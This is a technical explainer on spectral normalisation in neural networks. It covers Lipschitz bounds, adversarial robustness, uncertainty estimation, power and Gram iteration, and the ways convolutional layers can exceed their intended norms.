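# Spectral normalisation of neural networks and its effects on robustness, uncertainty and accuracy

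## What spectral normalisation does and why it is used

Spectral normalisation constrains the weights of a neural network during training. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of learned weights, which can increase or decrease the distance between two inputs. Spectral normalisation divides the matrix by the largest factor by which it can increase any such distance, so that the increase stays within a chosen limit. The technique became known for stabilising the training of image generators. Researchers have since applied it to classifiers, both to make predictions less sensitive to small changes in the input and to make a model's uncertainty grow as inputs move away from the training data. The same few lines of code serve both purposes, but normalisation alone is not enough to produce useful uncertainty.

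### Matrices, stretching and slopes

A simple network is a chain of matrix multiplications with a fixed nonlinear function between them:

$$f(x) = W^{L+1} a_L(W^L a_{L-1}(\dots a_1(W^1 x)\dots))$$

Here $x$ is the input, a list of numbers, each $W$ is a weight matrix, and each $a$ is an activation function, usually applied to each number separately. The most common activation, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Real layers also add a constant vector, the bias, which cancels in the difference between the layer's outputs for two inputs.

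Consider what one matrix does to lengths:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

It sends the vector (1, 1) to (3, 3), three times as long, and it sends (1, −1) to itself. Other directions fall in between: (1, 0) goes to (2, 1), a stretch of about 2.24. The circle of all vectors of length 1 becomes an ellipse with half-axes 3 and 1. Those half-axes are the singular values of $W$, and the largest of them is its spectral norm:

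$$\sigma(W) = \max_{h \neq 0} \frac{\|Wh\|_2}{\|h\|_2} = 3$$

Because $W$ is linear, the difference between two outputs is $W$ times the difference between the inputs, so the layer can also increase the distance between any two points by at most a factor of 3. Spectral normalisation replaces $W$ with $W/\sigma(W)$. In the example, the entries become 2/3 and 1/3, and the singular values become 1 and 1/3. Multiplying the result by a norm bound $c$ allows more or less stretching. Software usually estimates $\sigma(W)$ by power iteration, a repeated multiplication that takes little compute.

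A whole network is not linear, and the corresponding quantity for it is the Lipschitz constant, the smallest $K$ for which

$$\|f(u) - f(v)\|_2 \le K\|u - v\|_2$$

holds for every pair of inputs $u$ and $v$. For a linear map this is the spectral norm. For ReLU it is 1. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a survey, derive 1/4 for the sigmoid activation and 1/2 for softmax, where earlier papers had used 1. The product of the layers' constants is an upper limit on the constant of the network.

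The Lipschitz constant can be pictured as the steepness of a landscape in which position is the input, height above the sea is the score that decides between two classes, and the shoreline is the decision boundary. If the ground nowhere rises more than one metre in ten, a walker ten metres up is at least a hundred metres from the water, but on a coast with cliffs a walker at the same height may be one step from it. The global Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope anywhere on the map, and the local constant is the steepest slope within a stated distance of the walker, so a distant cliff raises only the global constant. This matters in practice because, as *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) explains, global bounds can grow exponentially with depth while the slopes near a given input stay much smaller, and a good local bound is enough to rule out a harmful small change to that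 input.

### Sensitive predictions and misplaced confidence

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, found by searching for one that alters the prediction. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change that would make a network assign an image to a chosen wrong class. They found a barely visible one for every sample they tried on every network they studied. On handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1, perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but left accuracy at 51%. The direction of a perturbation evidently matters far more than its size, as one would expect if the network stretches a few directions strongly and most others little.

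The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. It is positive when the prediction is right, and an adversarial perturbation has to push it to zero or below. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 100 changes no prediction but multiplies both the margins and the Lipschitz constant by 100. A small Lipschitz constant is therefore evidence of robustness only if it is small relative to the margins.

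A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, point out that this is a weak requirement on its own, because a predictor can meet it perfectly by ignoring its input and guessing according to how common each class is.

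An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a source unlike the training data, such as a photograph of a truck given to a digit classifier. Networks often assign such inputs to a class with high confidence. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the usual output layer, where confidence depends on distance from the decision boundaries. An input far from all the training data can also be far from any boundary, and the network will then classify it with high confidence.

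### From layer norms to normalised layers

The idea of controlling spectral norms dates back to the discovery of adversarial examples. In the same 2013 paper, Szegedy and colleagues computed an upper bound on how much each layer of AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, can stretch its input. The bounds were between 2.75 and 11 for the five convolutional layers and between 3.12 and 4 for the three fully connected layers. Multiplied together, the eight bounds allow a stretch by a factor of roughly 790,000, not counting the network's contrast-normalisation layers. Szegedy and colleagues cautioned that large bounds do not prove that adversarial examples exist, although small bounds rule them out. The latter holds only if the margins are not just as small. They proposed penalising the bounds in the hope of lowering error on new data, but gave no algorithm and did not test the idea.

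Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, supplied both. They added a penalty to the training loss:

$$\text{loss} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\ell} \sigma(W^\ell)^2$$

The case for penalising large spectral norms rests on the expectation that less sensitive networks generalise better. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so close to a given input it acts as a single matrix plus a constant. The product of the layers' spectral norms limits the spectral norm of that matrix. Small layer norms therefore limit sensitivity everywhere, including at unseen test inputs. The results support this expectation mainly for training with large batches. With 4,096 examples per batch, a DenseNet classifying small photographs into the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 reached 69.7% test accuracy with the penalty, 67.1% with ordinary weight decay and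 63.9% with neither. With 64 examples per batch, weight decay did better, reaching 71.8% against 70.9% with the penalty.

Robustness to attack was the aim of Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*. Their method holds all the singular values of a layer near a common value, typically 1, by following each training step with a small correction:

$$W \leftarrow (1+\beta)W - \beta WW^\top W$$

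The trained networks were attacked with the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single gradient step and changes every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that raises the loss. On clean images from CIFAR-10, a ten-class photograph set, the Parseval network scored 96.28% and a standard network 95.63%. The constraint helped most against perturbations of intermediate strength. The Parseval network led by 2.9 percentage points under the weakest perturbations tested, by 5.1 points (81.76% against 76.62%) when they were about one hundredth the length of the image vector, and by 1.9 points (69.10% against 67.21%) at a little over twice that size. At that last size, a standard network trained on adversarial examples scored 84.87%.

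Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018) introduced spectral normalisation in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*. A generative adversarial network has a generator that produces images and a discriminator that learns to tell them from real ones. The generator improves by following the discriminator's gradient, which can grow without limit or vanish. It can vanish because, when real and generated images do not overlap, some discriminator separates them perfectly and leaves the generator no gradient to follow. Miyato and colleagues restricted the discriminator to functions with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 by dividing each weight matrix by its estimated spectral norm. On three image datasets, this produced images as good as or better than those from earlier methods of stabilising training.

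### Penalising the norm and setting it

Miyato and colleagues distinguished their method from the earlier penalty, although Yoshida and Miyato worked on both. The penalty adds a term to the loss that grows with the norm. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the value that Yoshida and Miyato used, the example matrix with its norm of 3 adds 0.045 to the loss, and training will keep the norm at 3 if that lowers the classification loss by more. One therefore has to measure the final norm after training. Normalisation instead fixes the norm of the layer that acts on the data at a chosen value $c$, up to the error of the estimate, whatever happens to the underlying weights.

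The methods also treat the smaller singular values differently. Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights, which equals the sum of the squared singular values (in the example, 4 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 9 + 1). The table shows what each method does to the singular values 3 and 1, ignoring the effect of the training loss.

| Method | Effect on singular values 3 and 1 |
|---|---|
| Weight decay | Shrinks both gradually, by the same proportion |
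| Spectral norm penalty | Shrinks the 3 gradually, leaves the 1 alone |
| Parseval correction | Moves the 3 gradually towards 1, leaves the 1 alone |
| Spectral normalisation with c = 1 | Gives 1 and 1/3 immediately |

Some versions of spectral normalisation rescale a weight matrix only when its norm exceeds $c$, instead of always setting the norm to $c$. With $c = 1$, these versions leave a matrix of norm 0.4 unchanged, whereas strict normalisation scales it up to norm 1. *MaxGain* (2018) describes a related option, projected gradient methods, which keep each layer's norm below a user-specified value.

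Spectral normalisation can make a difference because it is applied throughout training, when the optimiser has to produce adequate margins without large norms. Dividing each matrix in a finished ReLU network without biases by its spectral norm would multiply every class score by the same positive factor, so every prediction would stay the same and every adversarial example would still work.

### An upper limit for robustness, a lower limit for uncertainty

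For robustness, the relevant condition is an upper limit on how much the network can stretch distances between inputs, but a useless network can easily satisfy it. A network that gives the same output for every input has a Lipschitz constant of 0, and no perturbation can change its prediction. Only the training loss penalises such a network.

Uncertainty estimation cannot tolerate that kind of indifference. Liu and colleagues consider a worst case in which the true labels outside the training domain could be anything. The best strategy is then to trust the model inside the domain and to spread probability evenly over all classes outside it. To follow that strategy a model needs distance awareness, meaning that its uncertainty rises as an input moves away from the training data. Pixel-by-pixel distance between images is a poor guide, so these methods generally measure distance between internal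 representations $h(x)$, and the representation has to preserve the distances that matter:

$$L_1\, d(x_1, x_2) \le \|h(x_1) - h(x_2)\| \le L_2\, d(x_1, x_2), \qquad 0 < L_1 < L_2$$

A map with both limits is bi-Lipschitz. The upper limit, $L_2$, is the robustness condition again. The lower limit, $L_1$, prevents feature collapse, in which the network maps clearly different inputs to nearly the same representation.

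van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, show collapse in two dimensions. They trained a network to separate two round clusters of points and then fed it a grid of unrelated points. Without constraints the network squeezed the whole plane onto a line, and a marked point that had been far from both clusters landed on top of one of them. No measure of distance applied after that step can recover the difference. In a larger test the authors asked whether the uncertainty of a model trained on CIFAR-10 could pick out photographs of house numbers as foreign. One method scored 0.498 with an unconstrained network, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, and 0.959 with a constrained one; a second method rose from 0.876 to 0.958. The comparison does not isolate normalisation, however, because the constrained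 networks also had a different architecture.

The remedy also depends on the architecture, because normalising a plain layer sets no lower limit on how much it shrinks distances. In the 2×2 example, dividing by 3 reduced the smaller singular value from 1 to 1/3. Two points that differ along (1, −1) therefore end up a third as far apart, and ten such matrices in a row divide the distance by about 59,000. A matrix with singular values 1 and 0 also has a spectral norm of 1, but it erases one direction. ReLU can remove differences too, because it maps both −1 and −5 to 0.

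The usual way to obtain a lower limit is a residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, so the block computes $x + g(x)$. If normalisation keeps the Lipschitz constant of $g$ at or below some $\alpha < 1$, $g$ can cancel only part of any difference between two inputs. The block then multiplies distances by a factor between $1-\alpha$ and $1+\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, for example, two inputs a distance of 1 apart produce outputs between 0.5 and 1.5 apart. Methods that attach a Gaussian process (a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data) to a network's representation often rely on this combination of normalisation and residual connections.

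The argument has two limitations in practice. First, it assumes that the distance $d$ reflects meaningful differences, and *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) notes that such a measure is hard to choose for high-dimensional data. Spectral norms control Euclidean distance, under which a photograph and a copy shifted by a few pixels can be far apart. Second, according to *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021), most work on these uncertainty methods finds that Lipschitz constants $\alpha$ above 1 perform better in practice. At those values, $g$ can cancel a difference completely, so the proof of a lower limit no longer applies.

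## Normalising a single layer

Normalising a layer means estimating the spectral norm of its weight matrix and dividing the matrix by that estimate. A full singular value decomposition would give the norm exactly, but computing one for every layer at every training step is slow. Most implementations instead use power iteration, which finds only the largest singular value. For a fully connected layer, this takes little computation and is usually accurate. For a convolution, the most common code estimates the norm of the wrong matrix, so the layer can stretch distances several times more than intended.

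### Power iteration

Power iteration starts from a vector $v$ of length 1 and repeats two updates:

$$u \leftarrow \frac{Wv}{\|Wv\|_2}, \qquad v \leftarrow \frac{W^\top u}{\|W^\top u\|_2}$$

The estimate $\hat\sigma$ is the length $\|Wv\|_2$. A full round multiplies $v$ by $W^\top W$ and rescales it to length 1. The multiplication stretches each singular direction by the square of its singular value, so $v$ turns towards the direction that $W$ stretches most.

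Take the matrix

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

with singular values $\sqrt{45} \approx 6.71$ and $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$. From $v = (1, 0)$, $Wv$ is (3, 4), so the first estimate is 5. The updates give $u = (0.6, 0.8)$ and then $v \approx (0.78, 0.62)$, already close to the leading direction (0.71, 0.71). The next estimate is 6.67, and the one after that agrees with the true norm to three decimal places.

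Apart from rounding, the estimate can never be too high, because it is the stretch along one particular direction and the norm is the largest stretch along any direction. An estimate that is too low is harmful because dividing by it leaves the layer's norm above the target of 1. Dividing $W$ by 5 gives a norm of 1.34, and dividing by 6.67 gives about 1.005.

The estimate improves faster when the gap between the two largest singular values is larger. In the example, the unwanted part of $v$ shrinks ninefold per round relative to the wanted part. With singular values of 1 and 0.99, it would shrink by only 2% per round. An estimate between 0.99 and 1 is good enough for most purposes, but not for a proof. If $v$ starts at (0.71, −0.71), the other singular direction, the estimate stays at 2.24. Miyato and colleagues point out that a random starting vector lies in such a direction with probability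 zero.

During training, one round per step is usually enough, because an optimiser step changes the weights only slightly and the previous singular vector is still nearly right. Miyato and colleagues therefore store $u$ between steps. With a norm bound $c$ (they used 1), each training step runs as follows:

1. Take the stored $u$, compute a new $v$ from $W^\top u$, then a new $u$ from $Wv$, scaling both to length 1.
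2. Compute $\hat\sigma = u^\top W v$.
3. Run the network with $\bar W = cW/\hat\sigma$ in place of $W$.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss and update the raw matrix $W$.
5. Keep $u$ for the next step.

Miyato and colleagues measured the layer norms of a discriminator trained this way. Most stayed between 1 and 1.05, slightly above the target, as expected when the estimates lag behind the weights. Two of the seven convolutional layers were off by more than 0.1 early in training and then settled. Training took about 10 to 20% longer on CIFAR-10 than with weight normalisation, which only rescales each row of the matrix. On the larger images of STL-10, it took almost the same time as with no normalisation.

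### The gradient through the division

The optimiser updates $W$, but the loss depends on $\bar W$, so the gradient has to pass through the division. Changing one entry of $W$ changes $\bar W$ directly and also changes the norm by which every entry is divided. The derivative of $\sigma(W)$ with respect to $W$ is the matrix $uv^\top$, built from the leading singular vectors. If $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $\bar W$, and $c = 1$, the gradient with respect to $W$ is

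$$\frac{1}{\sigma(W)}\left(G - \lambda\, uv^\top\right), \qquad \lambda = \sum_{i,j} G_{ij}\bar W_{ij}$$

Suppose that in the example only the top left entry of $\bar W$ affects the loss, with a slope of 1. Then $\lambda$ is 0.447, and the bracket becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} - 0.447\begin{pmatrix} 0.224 & 0.224 \\ 0.671 & 0.671 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & -0.1 \\ -0.3 & -0.3 \end{pmatrix}$$

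All four raw weights now receive a gradient. The entrywise products of this matrix and $W$ sum to 2.7 − 1.2 − 1.5 = 0, so the gradient has no component along $W$. This is expected because doubling $W$ leaves $\bar W$ unchanged. The correction matters most when enlarging the whole layer would reduce the loss, as is common when a classifier could still become more confident. In that case $\lambda$ is negative, and the correction term reduces the leading singular value of the raw weights. Miyato and colleagues interpret this as a penalty that adapts to the data and keeps the layer from concentrating on a single direction.

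A plain gradient step at right angles to $W$ always makes $W$ longer, so without weight decay the raw weights tend to grow. As they grow, the factor $1/\sigma(W)$ in the gradient makes later steps smaller. Because of this growth, anyone inspecting the layer has to look at $\bar W$ rather than $W$.

Implementations normally treat $u$ and $v$ as constants when computing the gradient, which is therefore exact once the vectors have converged but only approximate before then. Some implementations avoid this issue by taking an ordinary optimiser step and then rescaling the weights. The gradient then contains no correction term, and the rescaling undoes any growth the step produced. *Depthwise Separable Convolutions Allow for Fast and Memory-Efficient Spectral Normalization* (Runkel, Etmann and colleagues, 2021) describes this procedure as common.

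### Setting the norm or capping it

The procedure above sets the norm to $c$. The capped versions mentioned earlier divide only when the estimate exceeds $c$:

$$\text{set: } \bar W = \frac{c\,W}{\hat\sigma} \qquad\qquad \text{cap: } \bar W = \frac{W}{\max(1,\ \hat\sigma/c)}$$

*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) caps the layer's spectral norm at 1 and adds $10^{-6}$ to the denominator for numerical stability. The power iteration algorithm in *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026) also treats $c$ as an upper bound on the spectral norm.

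Both rules give the same upper limit, so capping is the natural choice if that limit is all one needs. Setting forces every layer to reach the limit in at least one direction, even a residual branch that would do better contributing almost nothing. However, it also prevents the optimiser from shrinking a layer's output towards zero. Runkel and colleagues tested a compromise in which the layer's norm is $K\tanh(s)$, with $K$ fixed and $s$ learned, so the norm can take any value below $K$. On CIFAR-10 they found that neither this nor a norm fixed at $K$ was clearly better.

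Capping is more sensitive to a low estimate. With $c = 6$, the first estimate of 5 in the example is below the cap, so the code does not rescale the matrix, even though its true norm is 6.71. Running ten or more rounds before the first training step mostly avoids this problem.

### Division and clipping

Division shrinks all singular values by the same factor. In the example, dividing by 6.71 turns 6.71 and 2.24 into 1 and 0.33. Clipping lowers only the singular values above the bound and leaves the rest alone, so clipping at 1 gives 1 and 1:

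$$\text{divided: } \begin{pmatrix} 0.45 & 0 \\ 0.60 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad \text{clipped: } \begin{pmatrix} 0.89 & -0.45 \\ 0.45 & 0.89 \end{pmatrix}$$

The clipped matrix is a rotation by about 27 degrees and preserves every distance. The divided matrix shrinks some distances, which tends to reduce the margins on which certificates depend. With a looser bound of 3, division gives singular values of 3 and 1, while clipping gives 3 and 2.24. The clipped matrix is the closest to the original of all matrices within the bound, measured by the sum of squared differences between entries.

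Exact clipping needs all the singular values above the bound, and the simplest way to get them is the full decomposition that power iteration was meant to avoid. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Telgarsky and Sundaram (2024), in *Spectrum Extraction and Clipping for Implicitly Linear Layers*, remove the excess one direction at a time instead:

$$W \leftarrow W - (\sigma_1 - c)\,u_1 v_1^\top$$

In the example with $c = 1$, the first pass lowers 6.71 to 1 and leaves 2.24 as the largest value, which a second pass then lowers to 1. The FastClip training method tracks the leading direction with one round of power iteration per training step and makes one pass every 100 steps, so the bound holds only approximately between passes.

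Their accuracy results favour clipping but do not isolate its effect. On CIFAR-10, an unconstrained ResNet-18 reached 94.77%, and one with all convolutional and dense layers clipped to 1 reached 95.28%. Of two methods that rescale the whole layer, that of Miyato and colleagues reached 94.82% and that of Gouk and colleagues 89.98%. Rescaling therefore either left accuracy almost unchanged or lowered it by about five points, depending on how each method estimated the norm. The method of Miyato and colleagues also held the layers to a looser bound than clipping or the method of Gouk and colleagues did, for a reason related to convolutions.

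### Why convolutions go wrong

A convolutional layer slides a small kernel across an image and computes the same weighted sum at every position. This is a linear map, so it has a matrix and a spectral norm, but the matrix is much larger than the kernel. A layer with a 3×3 kernel, 64 input channels and 64 output channels has 36,864 weights. On a 32×32 image, its matrix is 65,536 × 65,536.

Miyato and colleagues avoided this by flattening the kernel into a matrix with one row per output channel and one column for each combination of input channel and kernel position, here 64 by 576. This matrix describes what the layer does to a single patch of the image. But neighbouring patches overlap, and a pixel that lies in nine patches affects nine output positions.

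For example, a one-channel kernel that averages a 3×3 neighbourhood has nine entries of 1/9. Flattening it gives a single row of length $\sqrt{9/81} = 1/3$, so its estimated norm is 1/3. With circular padding, where the left edge continues at the right edge and the top at the bottom, the kernel leaves an image of constant brightness unchanged, so the layer's true norm is at least 1. It is exactly 1, because an average of shifted copies of an image cannot have a larger norm than the image. Normalising the flattened kernel to norm 1 multiplies its entries by 3 and so raises the layer's true norm to 3.

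In general, for a kernel of height $h$ and width $w$ moved one pixel at a time,

$$\sigma(W_{\text{flat}}) \;\le\; \sigma(\text{convolution}) \;\le\; \sqrt{hw}\;\sigma(W_{\text{flat}})$$

The left side holds because some image that is zero outside a single patch is stretched by at least $\sigma(W_{\text{flat}})$. The right side holds because the squared length of the output is a sum over all patches, and each pixel appears in at most $hw$ of them. Taking the square root gives the factor $\sqrt{hw}$, which is 3 for a 3×3 kernel and 7 for a 7×7 kernel. *Tensorion* (2026) gives the same factor for a different kernel norm that never exceeds the flattened norm. The factor holds for zero and circular padding, but can fail for padding that copies border pixels, because those pixels then appear in more patches.

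Miyato and colleagues noted in a footnote that stride and padding affect the norm, but only by "some predefined K". A constant can give the upper limit of this effect, but the actual factor depends on the kernel. For a 3×3 kernel with a 1 in the centre and zeros elsewhere, the convolution and the flattened kernel both have a norm of 1. The ratio of the two norms is therefore 1 for this kernel but 3 for the averaging kernel, so no single constant corrects both.

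Ordinary kernels are probably closer to the lower end at the start of training. *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (2024) reports norms for random 3×3 kernels with 64 channels. At a stride of 4, the kernel moves four pixels at a time, so no patches overlap and the flattened norm, 31.93, is exact. At a stride of 2, the norm was 38.14, about 1.2 times as large, compared with 2 times in the worst case. Training can raise the ratio, since smooth kernels that respond to large uniform areas resemble the averaging kernel.

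Even the true norm depends on the padding, stride and image size as well as the kernel. For the averaging kernel, it is 1 under circular padding at any image size. Under zero padding, it is 0.99 on a 32×32 image and 0.90 on a 7×7 image, because the zeros beyond the edge lower the averages. With circular padding and a stride of 2, it is 0.56.

### Computing the norm of a convolution

Dividing the kernel by $\sqrt{hw}$ times its flattened norm fixes this without extra computation. With zero or circular padding, the layer then stays within its bound, provided that the power iteration has converged. However, its norm may be far below the bound. For example, a 3 × 3 kernel with a single 1 in the centre would end up with a norm of 1/3.

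A more accurate approach runs power iteration on the convolution itself. The vector $v$ becomes an array with the shape of the layer's input. The layer's own convolution, without its bias, replaces multiplication by $W$, and the matching transposed convolution replaces multiplication by $W^\top$. Farnia, Zhang and Tse used this method in 2018, as did Gouk and colleagues. It handles the actual padding and stride, and its estimate converges to the true norm at the input size used, though still from below. Each round takes about as much computation as passing one image forwards and backwards through the layer. According to Runkel and colleagues, restarting the iteration at each training step multiplies the training time by almost the number of rounds. Storing the vectors between steps avoids this but can take several gigabytes of memory for three-dimensional medical scans.

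In *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (2019), Sedghi, Gupta and Long instead computed the norm with the Fourier transform, which splits an image into waves of different frequencies. With circular padding, a convolution never mixes frequencies. For a single channel, it multiplies each wave by a number, and the norm is the largest absolute value among these numbers. For the averaging kernel, the largest belongs to the constant wave and equals the sum of the entries, 1. With several channels, each frequency has a matrix with one row per output channel and one column per input channel, and the layer's norm is the largest norm among these matrices. The result is exact for circular padding and a stride of 1. For an $n \times n$ image and $c_{\text{ch}}$ channels, the method requires $c_{\text{ch}}^2$ Fourier transforms followed by $n^2$ singular value decompositions, according to *LFA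 applied to CNNs* (2025). With 64 channels and a 32×32 image, that means 4,096 transforms and 1,024 decompositions for a single layer.

Most networks use zero padding, for which the Fourier result is only an approximation. Enlarging the grid by the width of the padding turns it into an upper bound. This works because a zero-padded convolution is the same as surrounding the image with zeros, applying the circular convolution and cropping the result, and neither the zeros nor the cropping can increase lengths. For single-channel 3×3 kernels with random weights, Runkel and colleagues found that the bound's median excess over the true value fell from 17% on 7×7 inputs to 2% on 128×128 inputs. A stride greater than 1 only discards outputs, so the bound remains valid but becomes much looser. In a trained MobileNetV2, the average excess was 2.8% for the 13 layers with a stride of 1 and 75.6% for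 the four with a stride of 2.

*Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2023) introduced Gram iteration, which replaces the slow decompositions and approaches the norm from above. A matrix's Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It also equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it is never smaller than the largest singular value. Replacing $G$ by $G^\top G$ squares every singular value, so the largest accounts for more of the sum. Taking the matching root of the new Frobenius norm then gives a tighter upper bound. The table compares the two methods on the example matrix, whose true norm is 6.708.

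| Estimate | Power iteration | True norm after dividing | Gram iteration | True norm after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.000 | 1.342 | 7.071 | 0.949 |
| Second | 6.672 | 1.005 | 6.729 | 0.997 |
| Third | 6.708 | just above 1 | 6.708 | just below 1 |

Stopping Gram iteration early constrains the layer slightly more than necessary, whereas stopping power iteration early lets the layer exceed the bound. In a test by Delattre and colleagues, Gram iteration converged to numerical precision in fewer than 12 iterations, while power iteration had not done so after 2,000. For a convolution, they apply Gram iteration to the small matrices of all frequencies in parallel, assuming circular padding and a stride of 1. *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (2024) extends the method to zero padding by repeatedly convolving the kernel with itself, so that a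 3×3 kernel grows to 5×5, then 9×9.

FastClip makes no assumption about padding or stride. It computes $W^\top W v$ by automatic differentiation, as the gradient of half the squared length of the layer's output without its bias. This works for any layer that is linear apart from a bias, and for several such layers in a row. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues trained small networks on handwritten digits with four kinds of convolution, including reflected and replicated borders and strides of 2, and computed the true norm after every epoch. Only FastClip brought the norm to the target of 1 for all four kinds. In larger networks it also took less time per epoch than Gram iteration and a version of the Fourier method that supports strides. FastClip's developers ran these comparisons themselves, using the settings recommended by the developers of each competing method.

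Clipping a convolution is also less exact than clipping a matrix, because a small kernel can produce few sets of singular values. Halving the averaging kernel's response to constant images without changing anything else would require subtracting a tiny amount at every position of a kernel as large as the image, so the result would no longer be a 3×3 kernel. FastClip adjusts only the small kernel's existing weights, so lowering one singular value generally changes others. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found that convolutions needed smaller, repeated steps to remain stable.

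If the architecture can be chosen freely, depthwise separable layers make the problem much easier. Such a layer first filters each channel separately, then mixes the channels at each pixel with a 1×1 convolution. The largest Fourier coefficient over all channels bounds the norm of the filtering step. In the mixing step, each patch is a single pixel and patches do not overlap, so at a stride of 1 the flattened matrix gives the exact norm, and the stored vector has one number per channel. The product of the two norms bounds the norm of the whole layer. With this method, Runkel and colleagues trained MobileNetV2 on ImageNet in 3,074 seconds per epoch, 2% more than the 3,016 seconds needed without normalisation. On CIFAR-10, which has much smaller images, normalisation made a modified ResNet-34 take 63% longer, and the final dense layer accounted for a considerable part of the increase.

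| Method | Result | Padding and stride | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattened kernel | Too low by a factor of up to √(hw) | Ignores both | Very low |
| Flattened kernel times √(hw) | Upper bound once converged, often loose | Zero or circular padding, any stride | Very low |
| Power iteration through the layer | Approaches the true norm from below | Any, at a fixed input size | One forward and one transposed convolution per round; memory for stored vectors |
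| Fourier method | Exact for circular padding and stride 1 | Upper bound for zero padding on an enlarged grid; loose with strides | High |
| Gram iteration | Upper bound at every round | Circular with stride 1; a later version handles zero padding | Moderate, few rounds |
| FastClip | Close to the true norm, from below; clips | Any | Moderate |
| Depthwise separable layers | Upper bound, tight at stride 1 | Zero padding; loose with strides | 2% to 63% more training time |

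For ordinary training, power iteration through the layer with stored vectors is a sensible default. If a proof depends on the estimated spectral norm, the estimate must be an upper bound, which either Gram iteration or the scaled flattened norm provides.

### Checking that the bound holds

Published descriptions do not always show whether a layer obeys its bound. Dhar and colleagues state that their capped convolutions have a norm of at most 1 whether they use the Fourier method or five steps of power iteration, but the claim is justified only for the Fourier method with circular padding. Even when an upper bound is valid in theory, computing it by power iteration can give a value below the true norm. *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* reports one such bound for a 512-channel layer as 89.98 after 150 iterations, although the layer's norm was 90.12.

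A reliable check measures the finished layer from both sides. It uses the weights that the network applies in its forward pass, after the division, and the padding, stride and input size that the network will meet in use:

1. Run power iteration through the layer and its transpose from several random starts, without reusing the vector stored during training. Delattre and colleagues used 100 iterations for their reference values.
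2. Compute an upper bound by a method that is valid for the layer's padding.
3. Compare both numbers with $c$.

If power iteration gives a value above $c$ by more than rounding error, the layer's norm exceeds $c$, regardless of how the training code estimated it. If the upper bound is at or below $c$, the norm is within the limit. If $c$ lies between the two values, more iterations or a tighter upper bound will usually settle the question. The averaging kernel normalised by flattening stretches a constant image by a factor of 3, and the upper bound is $\sqrt{9} \times 1 = 3$, so the layer's norm is exactly three times its target. The check should cover the normalisation code as well as the trained weights. The original averaging kernel is a good test case because correct code for circular padding leaves it unchanged when $c = 1$. If batch normalisation follows the convolution, its scaling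 needs a separate check.

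## Bounding the whole network

A limit on every layer also limits the network as a whole. Suppose that a network applies layers with Lipschitz constants $K_1, \dots, K_L$ in turn. Two inputs $u$ and $v$ leave the first layer at most $K_1\|u-v\|_2$ apart. The second layer stretches that gap by at most $K_2$, and so on to the output:

$$\|f(u)-f(v)\|_2 \;\le\; K_L K_{L-1}\cdots K_1\,\|u-v\|_2$$

The factor on the right is the product bound. ReLU contributes a factor of 1, so for a plain ReLU network the bound is the product of the layers' spectral norms. If every layer has norm 1.5, the bound grows exponentially with depth, reaching 57.7 at ten layers and 3,325 at twenty. Small errors in normalising the layers have little effect. Ten layers of norm 1.05, the upper end of what Miyato and colleagues measured for most of their layers, give a bound of 1.63 instead of the intended 1. But if normalising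 the flattened kernel leaves each of ten 3×3 convolutions at its worst-case norm of 3, the bound is 59,049.

### Why the product bound is loose

The true constant can be far smaller than the product. Take two linear layers:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrices $A$ and $B$ each have a spectral norm of 2, so the product bound on the Lipschitz constant is 4. But $B$ shrinks the direction that $A$ stretches, and together they return every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. For a chain of ten such pairs, the bound is about a million and the constant is still 1. The product is exact only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction that the next layer stretches most.

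This looseness also causes a problem during training. Spectral normalisation with $c = 1$ changes the singular values of both matrices to 1 and 0.25. The product bound is then 1, but the pair multiplies every distance by 0.25. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues, 2023) warns that a chain of layers with Lipschitz constants of at most 1 can shrink distances too much in this way.

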